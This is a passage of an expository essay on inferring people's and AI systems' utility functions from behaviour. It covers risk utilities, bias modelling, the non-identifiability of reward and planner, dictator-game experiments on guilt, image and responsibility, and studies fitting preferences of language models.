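A choice between uncertain results also depends on the agent's attitude to risk. If Ana avoids even a small chance of offending Ben, an observer who assumes that she just maximises her expected reward will explain this by a large o. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, keep the two apart. In their model, a reward function r describes the task and a separate increasing function U describes the attitude to risk. The agent maximises the expected value of

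U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)

over a task with H steps. A straight-line U makes the agent neutral towards risk. If U flattens out as the total rises, the agent avoids risk, and if it gets steeper, the agent seeks it.

Such an agent may have to remember how much it has earned. Lazzati and Metelli describe a choice between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if they have earned nothing so far, but to gamble if they already have €1,000. A square-root utility of total earnings produces this pattern if the gamble's odds are even. With no past earnings, the €50 gives a utility of √50 ≈ 7.1 and the gamble gives an average of 6.1. With €1,000, the €50 gives 32.4 and the gamble gives 32.8. A policy that depends only on the current state can't switch between the two options unless the state includes past earnings.

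Lazzati and Metelli assume that the observer already knows the reward function r and wants to find the utility function U. This is impossible if every action has a known, fixed result, because every increasing U favours the plan with the highest total reward. Even when the agent chooses between gambles, observing it in one environment isn't enough. Someone who chooses €50 over an even chance of €150 or nothing shows only that U(50) is at least half of U(150), if U(0) is 0. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can both fit an agent's behaviour in one environment but have no optimal policy in common in another.

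Watching the agent in several environments helps for the same reason that asking several lottery questions helped with Ana's ranking. If the chance of €150 varies between environments, the chance at which the agent starts to gamble gives the ratio of U(50) to U(150). Lazzati and Metelli prove that an observer can determine U completely by seeing every deterministic optimal policy for all possible rewards and transition probabilities. Nobody could collect all that data, so in practice the observer is left with a range of possible functions, which shrinks as the environments become more varied.

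They also asked 15 people from their lab what they would do at each point of a five-step task with monetary rewards. Ten participants' answers depended on how much they had already earned. This is evidence against models that ignore past earnings, though the sample is small and unrepresentative. It is weaker evidence for this model, because past earnings could also influence people's choices in ways that don't maximise the expected value of any U.

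### When the observer assumes the wrong kind of mistake

The softmax rule treats mistakes as random, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a difficult talk with Ben would give Ana a utility of −3 on the day and 5 the day after. She discounts hyperbolically, dividing any gain or loss by 1 plus the number of days until it happens. On Monday, a talk on Friday is worth −3/5 + 5/6 ≈ 0.23, so she arranges one. On Friday it is worth −3 + 5/2 = −0.5, so she calls it off, and she repeats this every week.

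Suppose an observer sees only what she does on Fridays, and assumes softmax choices with little discounting. If the talk were worth 5 − 3 = 2 to her, the observer would expect her to cancel about 12% of the time, and the chance of five cancellations in a row would be about 1 in 40,000. The observer therefore concludes that she doesn't think the talk is worth having, and grows more confident with each cancellation.

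Errors in other parts of the model have similar effects. In the monthly dinners example, suppose the observer knows that g is 1 but thinks Ana's discount factor is 0.9 when it is 0.5. The observer then estimates o as 2.2 instead of 4. Lazzati and Metelli, citing Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2024), warn that a wrong model of behaviour can make an inferred reward function much less useful for explaining, predicting or imitating an agent.

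Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman proposed including the biases in the model. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this 2015 work as using Bayesian inference to estimate preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. In Ana's case, this requires data from both Mondays and Fridays. Her behavior on Fridays alone fits someone who doesn't value the talk, but that person would not keep arranging one every Monday.

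Such a model can find only the biases that its designers thought to include. It also doesn't determine which of Ana's decisions is the mistake. She might have been too optimistic on Monday and more realistic on Friday. Calling the Friday decision biased involves a judgement about what she really wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this judgement can't be derived from behaviour, however much is observed.

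### Can behaviour and simplicity identify the reward?

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and all its biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming that it knows the policy perfectly, so it can already predict everything the agent will do.

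Any reward function at all is then compatible with the agent's behaviour. For any R, there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. Armstrong and Mindermann concentrate on a few pairs that are easy to construct:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Produces π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else |
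| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else |
| The true planner applied to the negative of its input | The negative of the true reward function |

The last pair fits Ana's choices because the two minus signs cancel. It describes Ana as someone who wants to offend Ben and eat badly, but who plans so perversely that she does exactly what the real Ana would do. An assistant that accepted this description and planned competently would offend Ben as often as it could.

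Watching Ana in another environment could solve the earlier identification problem, but it can't solve this one, because the two Anas behave alike in every environment. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the paper's authors, compares them to two physical theories that always make the same predictions. No evidence can change the theories' relative probability, which doesn't matter to someone who only wants predictions. But an assistant needs to know whether to help Ana avoid offence or cause it.

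When several theories fit the evidence, scientists commonly prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument that simplicity doesn't help has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can produce π by running the planner on the reward function. This takes little extra code, so π is hardly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
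2. Anyone who has π can construct each of the first three pairs in the table with little extra code. Those pairs are therefore also close to the minimum complexity.
3. The fourth pair takes little more code than the true pair, because it only adds two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is much more complex than the first three, because it has to specify how biased the agent is in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce such details and separate them from what people actually want. The paper presents this part as a conjecture, supported by the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

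The argument is weaker against a common way of turning complexity into probability, which halves a theory's probability for each extra bit of code. Twenty extra bits make a theory about a million times less likely, so two pairs of "comparable" complexity can have very different probabilities. Such a prior could therefore favour the real Ana over her opposite. But code length depends on the programming language, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. The prior also doesn't help against the first three pairs if they are simpler than the true one.

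### Assumptions that could rule out the wrong answers

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as approximately rational. Observation alone can't establish these assumptions. One example is that Ana usually does better than chance at getting what she wants. This rules out the possibility that she perversely fails at everything, but the observer must still decide which particular choices are mistakes.

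Psychology can help with those decisions. Once we accept that a social security number is no reason to pay more for wine, experiments can measure how much it distorts the price people will pay. But the experiments don't prove that the effect is a mistake rather than an odd taste. In other cases, people disagree about what is rational. Slovic and Tversky (1974) found that participants disagreed about which answers to Allais's choice problems were reasonable, and that some changed their minds after hearing arguments.

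An observer could also study the agent's mistakes in tasks where its goal is known. For example, they could watch Ana play a game for a prize, learn how her planning goes wrong, and use the same planner to interpret her dinner bookings. Armstrong and Mindermann call a 2019 submission that learns the planner a promising first try. It starts from a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit systematic mistakes. This kind of approach assumes that the prize is what Ana wants from the game, and that she plans dinners in much the same way as she plays. But she may be more or less careful with the prize than with Ben.

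People seem to make such assumptions all the time. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* summarises evidence that children understand by about 18 months that others can have different preferences from their own. Preschool children can also use statistical evidence to infer what someone prefers. Suppose that 20% of the toys in a large box are ducks and someone takes out five ducks in a row. Picking at random would produce this result about once in 3,000 attempts, so it suggests that the person likes ducks. The same result would be no evidence of a preference if the box contained only ducks. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, showed that a simple choice model from economics matches children's inferences from this kind of evidence. Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp later found support for the approach with adults in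 more complex settings.

Inverse planning is the idea that people imagine how a roughly rational person would act and reason backwards to the beliefs and desires that best explain what they see. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, even one action can change an observer's estimate. This is possible only because the observer already assumes a good deal about how people plan.

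The experiments show that people's inferences resemble a particular model's, but not that either is right about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their result applies to people as much as to machines. They take how often people's judgements agree as evidence that people share normative assumptions. An assistant that adopted these assumptions would probably interpret Ana much as her friends do, including when they all misunderstand her.

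### Predicting an agent in conditions nobody has observed

Even an observer who knows the agent's utility function may be unable to predict its choices in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an AI system that maximises expected utility according to its own model of the world. The observer sees its decisions, their effects and the resulting utility. They also assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

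Their example is a medical system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In 40% of patients, blood pressure is naturally at a certain level. The system now has to treat people who all take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to that level. It has never seen what this drug would do to the other 60%. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that agree about everything so far:

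| Model | Good results from treatment 0 with the drug | Good results from treatment 1 with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% |
| Second | 80% | 40% |

The system could believe either model, and the observer cannot tell which. The system would choose treatment 1 under the first model and treatment 0 under the second.

Past behaviour still limits what the system could believe. Patients who naturally have the right blood pressure and do well on treatment 1 make up 40% of all patients, compared with 20% for treatment 0, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of 0.2. In the worst case for treatment 1, the unobserved 60% would all do well on treatment 0 and badly on treatment 1, so its overall advantage would be 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. In the best case it would be 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The observer could rule out treatment 0 only if the worst case were above zero. That can't happen here, because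 the observed 40% can give treatment 1 an advantage of at most 0.4, and the other 60% could take away 0.6. To rule out treatment 0, more than half of all patients would need to have the right blood pressure naturally, and treatment 1 would have to do sufficiently better among them.

These limits disappear if the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer then can't rule out any decision, however much past behaviour is available. Observations from more environments, or information about the patients in the new environment, narrow the range of possible decisions again.

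The calculation also assumes that the observer has measured the utility the system pursues. Training might instead have given the system a different but related goal. If 90% of the results that are good by the observer's measure are also good by the system's, the lower bound on treatment 1's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, the bound falls to −1, the lowest possible value.

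## Measuring social motives in experiments

Suppose Ben is disappointed whenever his friends eat anywhere but his diner, whoever made the decision. Ana books the diner, although she prefers the food at the good restaurant. She may care how Ben feels, fear his opinion of her, or not want to be the one who let him down. Any one of these motives would explain the booking.

Ana's assistant needs to know which motive she has. If she cares how Ben feels, the assistant should book the diner even if Ben will never know who chose. If she fears his opinion of her, it can book the restaurant whenever he won't connect the decision with her. If she dislikes being responsible for the choice, she may be happy with the restaurant as long as somebody else picks it.

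Economists often study social motives with the dictator game. One person, the dictator, divides a sum of money with an anonymous receiver, who has to accept the division. A dictator who cared only about their own money would give nothing, but on average dictators give 20% to 30% of the sum.

### Including other people's payoffs

One explanation is that people care how much others get. In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, asked why people exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets but not when two people bargain with each other. They showed that a dislike of inequality among some of the population could explain this and several similar puzzles. For two people, their utility function is

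U(x, y) = x − α max(y − x, 0) − β max(x − y, 0)

Here x is the agent's own payoff and y is the other person's. The agent's utility falls by α for each unit by which she is behind and by β for each unit by which she is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind is at least as bad as being ahead (α ≥ β) and that β is at least 0 but below 1. With more than two people, the model averages these losses over everyone else.

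A dictator with $10 to divide and a β of 0.6 gets a utility of 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4 from keeping everything. Keeping $8 gives her 8 − 0.6 × 6 = 4.4, and an equal split gives her 5, so she splits the money equally. If β is 0.4, the same three options give her 6, 5.6 and 5, so she keeps everything. Each dollar she gives away costs her a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so giving raises her utility only if β is above 0.5.

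The formula therefore predicts that dictators give half or nothing, except when β is exactly 0.5. Real gifts vary more. *What you don't know won't hurt me* (Dana, Cain and Dawes, 2006) reports an experiment with 40 dictators in which 30% offered half of their $10, 33% offered nothing, and the rest offered amounts in between. A penalty that grows faster as the gap widens could account for the gifts in between, so this result alone isn't evidence against the idea that people care about payoffs.

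### Estimating types of people

When the agent is ahead, Fehr and Schmidt's formula simplifies to (1 − β)x + βy, so β is the weight she puts on the other person's payoff. When she is behind, the weight is −α. In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) estimated these weights from choices. They let either weight be positive or negative, so that their model could also describe altruism and spite.

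In each of 39 dictator games, a subject chose between two pairs of payoffs. If she gives up one point so that the other person gains one, her weight on the other's payoff must be above 0.5, assuming she made no mistake. Bruhin and colleagues narrowed down the weight by varying how many points she had to give up for each point the other person gained. To allow for mistakes, they used a softmax choice model like those in earlier sections.

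They also tested whether the way a menu comes about affects the subject's choice. In one game, the subject can take 1,050 points and give the other person 270, or take 690 and give 390. In another version, the other person can first impose 550 points for the subject and 530 for themselves, but passes up that option and lets her choose. Her two options are the same as before, so if she chooses differently, she is responding to the other person's kindness. Other games began with an unkind move.

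The subjects were students in Zurich, who made 117 choices in each of two sessions three months apart. Bruhin and colleagues analysed 160 of them, after dropping 14 who had switched back and forth as the price of helping rose. They assumed that the population consists of a few types, and estimated each type's weights and its share of the population. Three types gave the clearest assignment of people to types:

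| Type | Share of subjects | Pays to give the other person $1 when ahead | Pays to give the other person $1 when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | About 40% | 86 cents | 19 cents |
| Moderately altruistic | About 50% | 15 cents | 7 cents |
| Averse to being behind | About 10% | No significant amount | Pays to reduce the other's payoff instead |

No purely selfish type appeared, and kindness and unkindness mattered less than who was ahead. Bruhin and colleagues also report that the third type would pay 78 cents to take a dollar away from someone who is ahead. That figure looks too high, because in their utility function it implies a weight of about −3.5, and they designed the games to measure only weights between −3 and 1.

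Other populations may contain different types. Bruhin and colleagues cite Kerschbamer and Müller's study of 3,500 people in Germany. About two thirds of them disliked inequality both when ahead and when behind, a pattern that none of the three Zurich types has.

When the Zurich students later played trust games, people of the third type sometimes repaid a person who had trusted them, if it didn't cost too much. According to their estimated weights, they would never do so. They might have felt an obligation, or cared what the other person thought of them, and a weight on payoffs doesn't represent either motive. The altruists' weights are limited in a similar way, because 86 cents measures how much someone will give up for another person, whatever the reason.

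### An option to take money

*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) varied the dictator's options instead of the price of giving. In the first version, both players received $5, and the dictator received another $5, any part of which she could give to the other player in steps of 50 cents. In the second version, she could also take $1 from the other player, and in the third, up to $5. In the fourth, both players first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

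| Version | Dictators | Share who gave something | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Could also take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Could also take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Could take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't explain the fall from 71% to 10%. Anyone who gives money in the first version has a β above 0.5, unless she is indifferent or makes a mistake. Taking money would widen the gap, so she would like it even less than giving nothing. Adding the option to take should not change her gift.

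It makes more sense if people dislike choosing the most selfish option on the menu. Keeping everything they have is the most selfish option when they can only give, but it looks moderate when they can also take. This is menu dependence, as in Sen's example of the guest and the last mango.

Nicholas Bardsley had already found a similar effect in an experiment published in 2008, in which dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. Other researchers have since replicated the drop in giving.

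These experiments show that the menu affects what dictators choose, but they don't show why. A dictator may want to avoid looking selfish to the receiver or the experimenter, or feeling selfish herself. She may also treat the menu as information from the experimenter, reading a menu that only lets her give as a request for a gift, and one that lets her take as a sign that all the money is hers.

The drop in giving also doesn't show that dictators are selfish underneath, since about half of those who could take $5 took less than that. When the money was earned, 66% neither gave nor took anything, so most dictators apparently thought the other player had a right to keep it. Receivers also tend to end up with more when dictators must take more to reach the same final payoffs. Taking itself therefore seems to lower the dictator's utility, much as deciding lowers Ana's.

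### Paying to leave unseen

Dana and colleagues tested whether dictators care what the receiver knows. Each dictator first decided how to divide $10, in whole dollars. Before the receiver heard anything about the game, the experimenters offered the dictator $9 to leave. If she accepted, the receiver would get nothing and would never learn about the game.

A dictator who cares only about payoffs, whether their own or the receiver's, should refuse the $9 offer, because they could instead keep all $10, or keep $9 and give the receiver $1. Yet 11 of the 40 dictators took the offer, including two who had planned to keep all $10.

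The dictators who left might have wanted to escape responsibility for the receiver, to limit their own options, or to do what the experimenters seemed to want. A second experiment tested these explanations by adding a private version of the game, in which receivers never learned where any gift came from because the experimenters added it to their pay for another task. Leaving would still have let the dictator escape responsibility, but only one dictator left. In the ordinary version, a substantial share left again. Across the two experiments, about a third of dictators in the ordinary game left and took the $9.

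This is good evidence that the receiver's knowledge matters to some people, but it doesn't show whether they fear looking selfish or want to spare the receiver disappointment. Someone who hears that a stranger had $10 and shared none of it may feel worse than someone who never hears about the money. So a dictator who leaves could still care about the receiver's feelings, even though she does nothing for the receiver's income. Also, most dictators stayed, and many of those gave money.

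In the trust game, one player entrusts money to another, who can repay the trust or keep the money. Li and Cox, in *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, compared two versions with identical monetary payoffs. More people kept the money when the experimenters obscured the betrayal than when they revealed it. Here too, the people who kept the money may have cared about the other player's feelings, their own reputation, or both.

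### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid a hard choice by not finding out how it would affect the other person. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, gave dictators two options, one paying them $6 and the other $5. In the basic version, the dictator knew that the receiver would get $1 if the dictator took the $6 and $5 if the dictator took the $5. In another version, the dictator didn't know whether the receiver's payoffs were these or the reverse, but could find out for free by clicking a button.

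A dictator who cares about the receiver's payoff has good reason to click, because if the payoffs turn out to be the other way round, she can take the $6 and the receiver will also get $5. But some dictators chose not to find out, and dictators were significantly less generous overall than in the basic version. Dana, Weber and Kuang also found that dictators were less generous when the receiver was left unsure how the dictator's action had led to the result.

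A dictator who stays ignorant has an excuse, because she can tell herself that she didn't knowingly leave anyone with $1. This suggests that some people care more about their own responsibility or self-image than about the result. But the receiver might also accept this excuse, and some people may skip the button out of haste. Other researchers later confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment, in which even the experimenters couldn't tell who had made which choice, so fear of the experimenter's opinion is a less likely explanation.

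A choice made in ignorance is hard for an observer to interpret. If Ana books the restaurant without asking whether Ben would mind, she may not care about his feelings, or she may care enough that she would have felt bound to book the diner if she had asked.

### Letting someone else decide

Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher studied responsibility more directly in *Shifting the Blame* (2012). One player could choose an equal division, which gave each of four players 5 points, or an unequal one, which gave 9 points each to her and a second player and 1 each to two receivers. She could also let the second player choose. A receiver could then pay to deduct points from the others.

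When the first player chose the unequal division herself, receivers mostly punished her. When she let the second player decide and that player chose the unequal division, they mostly punished the second player. Receivers got 1 point each in both cases, so they were punishing people for their part in the decision as well as for the result. First players were also more willing to hand over the choice when receivers could punish.

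The punishments measure how other people assign responsibility, but they are weaker evidence of whether the first player minds being responsible. She may have delegated because she wanted to avoid losing points, because she felt better about an unfair result that someone else had chosen, or because she thought the second player should have a say. If she delegates when nobody can punish her, she isn't doing it to avoid losing points, but she could still have either of the other reasons. Similarly, if Ana lets her assistant choose the restaurant, the observer can't tell whether she wants to avoid being blamed by Ben or blaming herself.

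### Utility that depends on beliefs

To represent these motives, economists let utility depend on what people believe as well as on what they receive. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg developed a theory of guilt aversion, in which an agent dislikes giving others less than they expected. For a dictator with $10 who gives t, a simple version is

U = 10 − t − λ max(e − t, 0)

Here e is the amount she thinks the receiver expects, and λ is how much guilt she feels for each dollar she gives below that amount. If λ is above 1, each dollar she gives up to e spares her more guilt than the dollar is worth to her, so she gives exactly e. If λ is below 1, she gives nothing.

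This formula can explain why people would pay to leave the game. Suppose a dictator believes that a receiver who hears about the game will expect $5. With a λ of 0.5, she keeps everything, and her utility is 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. With a λ of 2, she gives $5, and her utility is 5. Leaving is worth 9 in either case, because a receiver who hasn't heard of the game expects nothing. In the private game, e is 0 whether or not she leaves, so she stays and keeps the $10.

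The formula also predicts that people who plan to give and people who plan to keep everything may both leave. This fits the results of Dana, Cain and Dawes, who found almost no relationship between the size of the planned gift and the decision to leave.

An observer can't tell from a ranking of payoffs whether the dictator feels guilt. Suppose she thinks the receiver expects $3, and gives $3. As long as e stays at 3, her utility depends only on the two payoffs, so a utility function without beliefs can produce the same ranking. That function could describe someone who just thinks $7 for herself and $3 for the receiver is the best division. The two dictators would behave differently if they thought the receiver expected $5, but the observer can't test this without knowing what the dictator believes the receiver expects.

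Even if the observer knows that she is averse to guilt, a gift of $3 shows only that λ is above 1 and e is 3. A gift of nothing could mean that λ is low or that e is 0. The same difficulty arose in inferring Ana's utility from her bookings when her beliefs about Ben were unknown.

One remedy is to ask dictators what they think receivers expect. Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2000), whom Dana, Cain and Dawes cite, found that people who thought others expected more gave more. But generous people may just assume that everyone expects generosity. It's more convincing to change the receiver's expectations and see whether the gift changes, as in the exit experiment.

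Social image is another belief-dependent motive. In a model by James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim, people want others to think they are fair, so their utility depends on what an audience infers from their choice. This helps explain why so many dictators give exactly half. Giving slightly less would save them little money but make them appear to care less about fairness.

Andreoni and Bernheim tested the model by sometimes letting chance decide the division. Receivers knew how likely this was, but couldn't tell whether chance or the dictator was responsible for a small gift. To see why this should matter, suppose that half of all dictators would give nothing and the other half would give $5, while chance always gives nothing. If chance never intervenes, a receiver who gets nothing knows that the dictator is selfish. If chance intervenes with probability p, the probability that the dictator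 is selfish is

0.5 / (p + (1 − p) × 0.5) = 1 / (1 + p)

When p is 0.75, this is only 57%, so keeping everything damages the dictator's image much less. As the model predicts, more dictators chose the small gift when chance was more likely to intervene.

The experiment doesn't completely separate image from guilt. A receiver who knows that chance will probably leave them with nothing also expects less, so a guilt-averse dictator has less reason to give as well. To distinguish the two motives, an experimenter would have to ask receivers what they expect, tell the dictators their answers, and compare dictators who face the same expectation but different chances of being found out.

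### Language models in social dilemmas

People's motives are hard to separate partly because their choices also contain mistakes. The same is true of language models. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate preferences and mistakes together in what they call the Preference-Behavior Model. Its utility function is

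U = (1/10) × {θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θₑ|X − Y| + θᵥE}

X is the agent's total earnings, Y is its partner's, and E is a measure of environmental benefit. The parameters have these meanings:

- θₘ is the weight on earnings.
- θₐ is the share of that weight that goes to the partner's earnings, from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for one that values only the partner's earnings.
- θₑ is the weight on reducing inequality, and is negative for an agent that favours inequality.
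- θᵥ is the weight on the environment.

The sizes of θₘ, θₑ and θᵥ must add up to 1, which fixes the scale that choices alone can't determine. Unlike Fehr and Schmidt's formula, this one treats inequality the same way whoever is ahead.

Five more parameters describe how choices depart from maximising this utility:

- how closely choices follow the calculated values of the actions
- how much the agent discounts later gains and losses
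- how often it considers only the current round
- how strongly it tends to repeat or avoid its previous action
- how often it chooses at random

An agent that contributes little to a shared project might place little weight on its partner's earnings, or it might ignore benefits that arrive in later rounds. Abels and colleagues therefore use Bayesian inference to estimate all the parameters at once, so that the estimated preferences reflect uncertainty about the agent's mistakes.

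The experiments applied the method to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games, each lasting one to five rounds. In a public goods game, each contribution costs the contributor money but increases the players' combined earnings. In a collective-risk game, both players may suffer a loss if they contribute too little together. In a common-pool game, they draw on a shared stock that can collapse. The prompt disclosed the fixed rule that the partner followed, which reduces the risk of mistaking a model's wrong belief about the partner for a preference.

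Abels and colleagues also gave the models fifteen sets of one-off choices targeting the same preferences. Ten of these were established tests, including one based on the games of Bruhin and colleagues. When the models had no instructions about what to value, their answers to these tests implied roughly equal weight on their own and the partner's earnings, while their choices in the games implied almost no weight on the partner's. The tests also implied much more concern for the environment than the games did.

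A difference this large changes the predictions. Suppose each token contributed in the public goods game returns 0.4 tokens to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the partner. The contributor loses 0.6 tokens, so an agent that cares only about the two players' earnings should contribute if 0.8θₐ exceeds 0.6(1 − θₐ), that is, if θₐ is above about 0.43. The tests' estimate of about 0.5 predicts contributions, while the estimate from the games predicts none.

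All three models earned more for themselves in every game than their test answers predicted. Poor planning can't fully explain the gap, because the gap persisted in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for.

In a further experiment, Abels and colleagues told the models what to value, using 23 descriptions with known target weights. The estimates from the games correlated with these targets at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game, compared with 0.83 for the tests. But even simple instructions had uneven effects across games. When a model was told to care only about the environment, the average estimated weight was 0.985 in the collective-risk game, 0.879 in the public goods game and only 0.423 in the common-pool game.

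A model fitted in one game predicted actions in the other games fairly well. Abels and colleagues compared its predictions with those of an ideal planner that knew the target weights and almost never made mistakes. In most transfers, the model predicted the right action at least as often as the ideal planner did. The exceptions were transfers to the common-pool game for Qwen and from the common-pool game to the public goods game for Muse. Models fitted in the collective-risk game transferred best, perhaps because that game shares features with both of the others.

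The transferred model also assigned higher probabilities to the actions taken, but this is less impressive because the ideal planner was almost certain of every prediction, so the measure penalised it heavily for each mistake. Since Abels and colleagues transferred the preferences and the error parameters together, successful predictions don't show that the preferences alone carry over. Better evidence that they do is that separate estimates from different games generally correlated well with each other. For earnings and the environment, these correlations were stronger than those with the test results.

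The Preference-Behavior Model has no terms for blame, expectations or the menu of options, so it can't distinguish the motives that the dictator experiments uncovered. If a model keeps more for itself in the games because their wording suggests a competition, this will probably show up in the fit as selfishness. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game and one wording for each set of instructions, so the effect of wording remains untested. They also acknowledge that fitting preferences and errors together may not separate them uniquely.

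### Changing one condition at a time

To find out why Ana books the diner, an observer can change who picks the restaurant and who Ben thinks picked it. In each case, the observer asks how much better the restaurant's food would have to be before she preferred to eat there. When a draw decides, she says which result she hopes for. Suppose she gives the first three answers in this table:

| Who picks | Who Ben thinks picked | Motives against the restaurant | Extra food value needed |
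|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana | Ben's feelings, his opinion, responsibility | 3 |
| Ana | A draw | Ben's feelings, responsibility | 2 |
| A draw | A draw | Ben's feelings | 1.5 |
| A draw | Ana | Ben's feelings, his opinion | 2.5 if the motives add up |

Hiding her decision from Ben reduces the required value by 1, so his opinion of her is worth 1 to Ana. Letting a draw decide reduces it by another 0.5, so avoiding responsibility is worth 0.5 to her. The remaining 1.5 is concern for Ben's feelings. If Ana's answer in the last row is far from 2.5, the motives don't simply add up, perhaps because she minds blame more when she deserves it.

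This works only if nothing else changes between the rows. Ben might be more disappointed if he thinks Ana picked the restaurant than if he thinks it was chosen by a draw, and then the first difference would partly reflect Ana's concern for his feelings. The observer should therefore tell Ana how disappointed Ben will be and keep that the same in every case.

People may misjudge how they would act in imaginary cases like these. An experiment with real choices can hide whether a person made the choice, without deceiving anyone, by letting chance decide some of the time. It can also withhold the source of the money. *Giving in Dictator Games* (Koch and Normann, 2006) compared an ordinary double-blind game with one in which receivers didn't know where the money came from, or even that they were in an experiment. Givers in the second game can't be trying to look good to the receiver, though they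 could still be trying to feel good about themselves.

To test the effect of the menu separately, the observer could add the option of holding the dinner without inviting Ben, while keeping the chooser and Ben's knowledge the same. If Ana now picks the good restaurant for everyone, she may have been avoiding whichever option was unkindest rather than protecting Ben's feelings. Before drawing that conclusion, the observer should check that Ana hasn't inferred something from the new option, such as that the rest of the group is tired of Ben.

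The observer should also ask about each motive separately: how disappointed Ana thinks Ben would be, what she thinks he expects her to do, what she thinks he would think of her, and how responsible she would feel. If the observer asks only why she chose the diner, she may give the most flattering reason. Concern about what others think can also affect her answers, so she should be able to give them without Ben, or anyone else whose opinion she cares about, finding out.

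## Testing whether an inferred utility function predicts new choices

A utility function can reproduce every answer an observer used to fit it and still be wrong about everything else. The fit to Ana's four dinners, for example, could not have failed. The observer learns more by predicting something that played no part in the fit. There are four kinds of prediction to try, and each is usually harder than the one before:

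- comparisons that the observer left out of the fit
- answers to altered questions, where the alteration should make no difference or should push the answer in a known direction
- answers given in a different context
- behaviour outside the questionnaire

### Measuring plan V

In plan V, the group votes for the good restaurant, but Ana has offended Ben. The additive function from the lottery questions gives V a utility of 0.6 (baseline) + 0.4 (good food) − 0.9 (offence) = 0.1. Ana should therefore be indifferent between V and a lottery with a 10% chance of W and a 90% chance of Z.

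Suppose she is indifferent at 30% instead, so that V is worth 0.3. Small errors in her earlier answers are unlikely to explain this. V differs from Z only in who decides, as X does from Y, so under additivity V must exceed Z by as much as X exceeds Y, which is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Even if both numbers are off by 0.05, the predicted value of V can't exceed 0.2.

So additivity fails, and the natural explanation is that offence lowers Ana's utility less when she isn't responsible for the decision. In V, it lowers her utility by 0.7. A revised function could subtract 0.7 for any offence and another 0.2 when her own decision causes it. But that function has five unknowns for five measured utilities, so it fits perfectly and needs a separate test. The extra 0.2 might instead arise because Ana minds deciding more when the food is good, perhaps because choosing it looks selfish. To test this, the observer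 could ask about a week when Ben is away and Ana picks the good restaurant. That dinner is worth 0.9 if the extra 0.2 comes from the offence, and 0.7 if it comes from choosing the good food.

The old function still ranks all five dinners correctly, because V falls between Y and Z whether its utility is 0.1 or 0.3. But it can get gambles wrong. Given a choice between V for certain and a gamble with a 20% chance of W and an 80% chance of Z, an assistant using the old function would take the gamble, while Ana would take V. This error matters if the assistant needs to know the differences in utility between the plans as well as their order.

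### Held-out comparisons in language models

Language models make a good test case because they can answer thousands of such questions, whereas Ana would tire after a few dozen. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 outcomes as short statements, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They gave 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, telling it to answer only "A" or "B". Each model answered each question ten times with the options in one order and ten times in the other.

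Mazeika and colleagues then fitted Thurstone's model with a separate mean and error size for each outcome, estimating 1,000 unknowns from 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs. To test the fit, they drew other pairs at random and checked whether the language model usually picked the outcome with the higher fitted utility. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o correctly predicted its usual choice in 92.0% of these pairs, while those fitted to an agent that answers at random were right in 50.3%.

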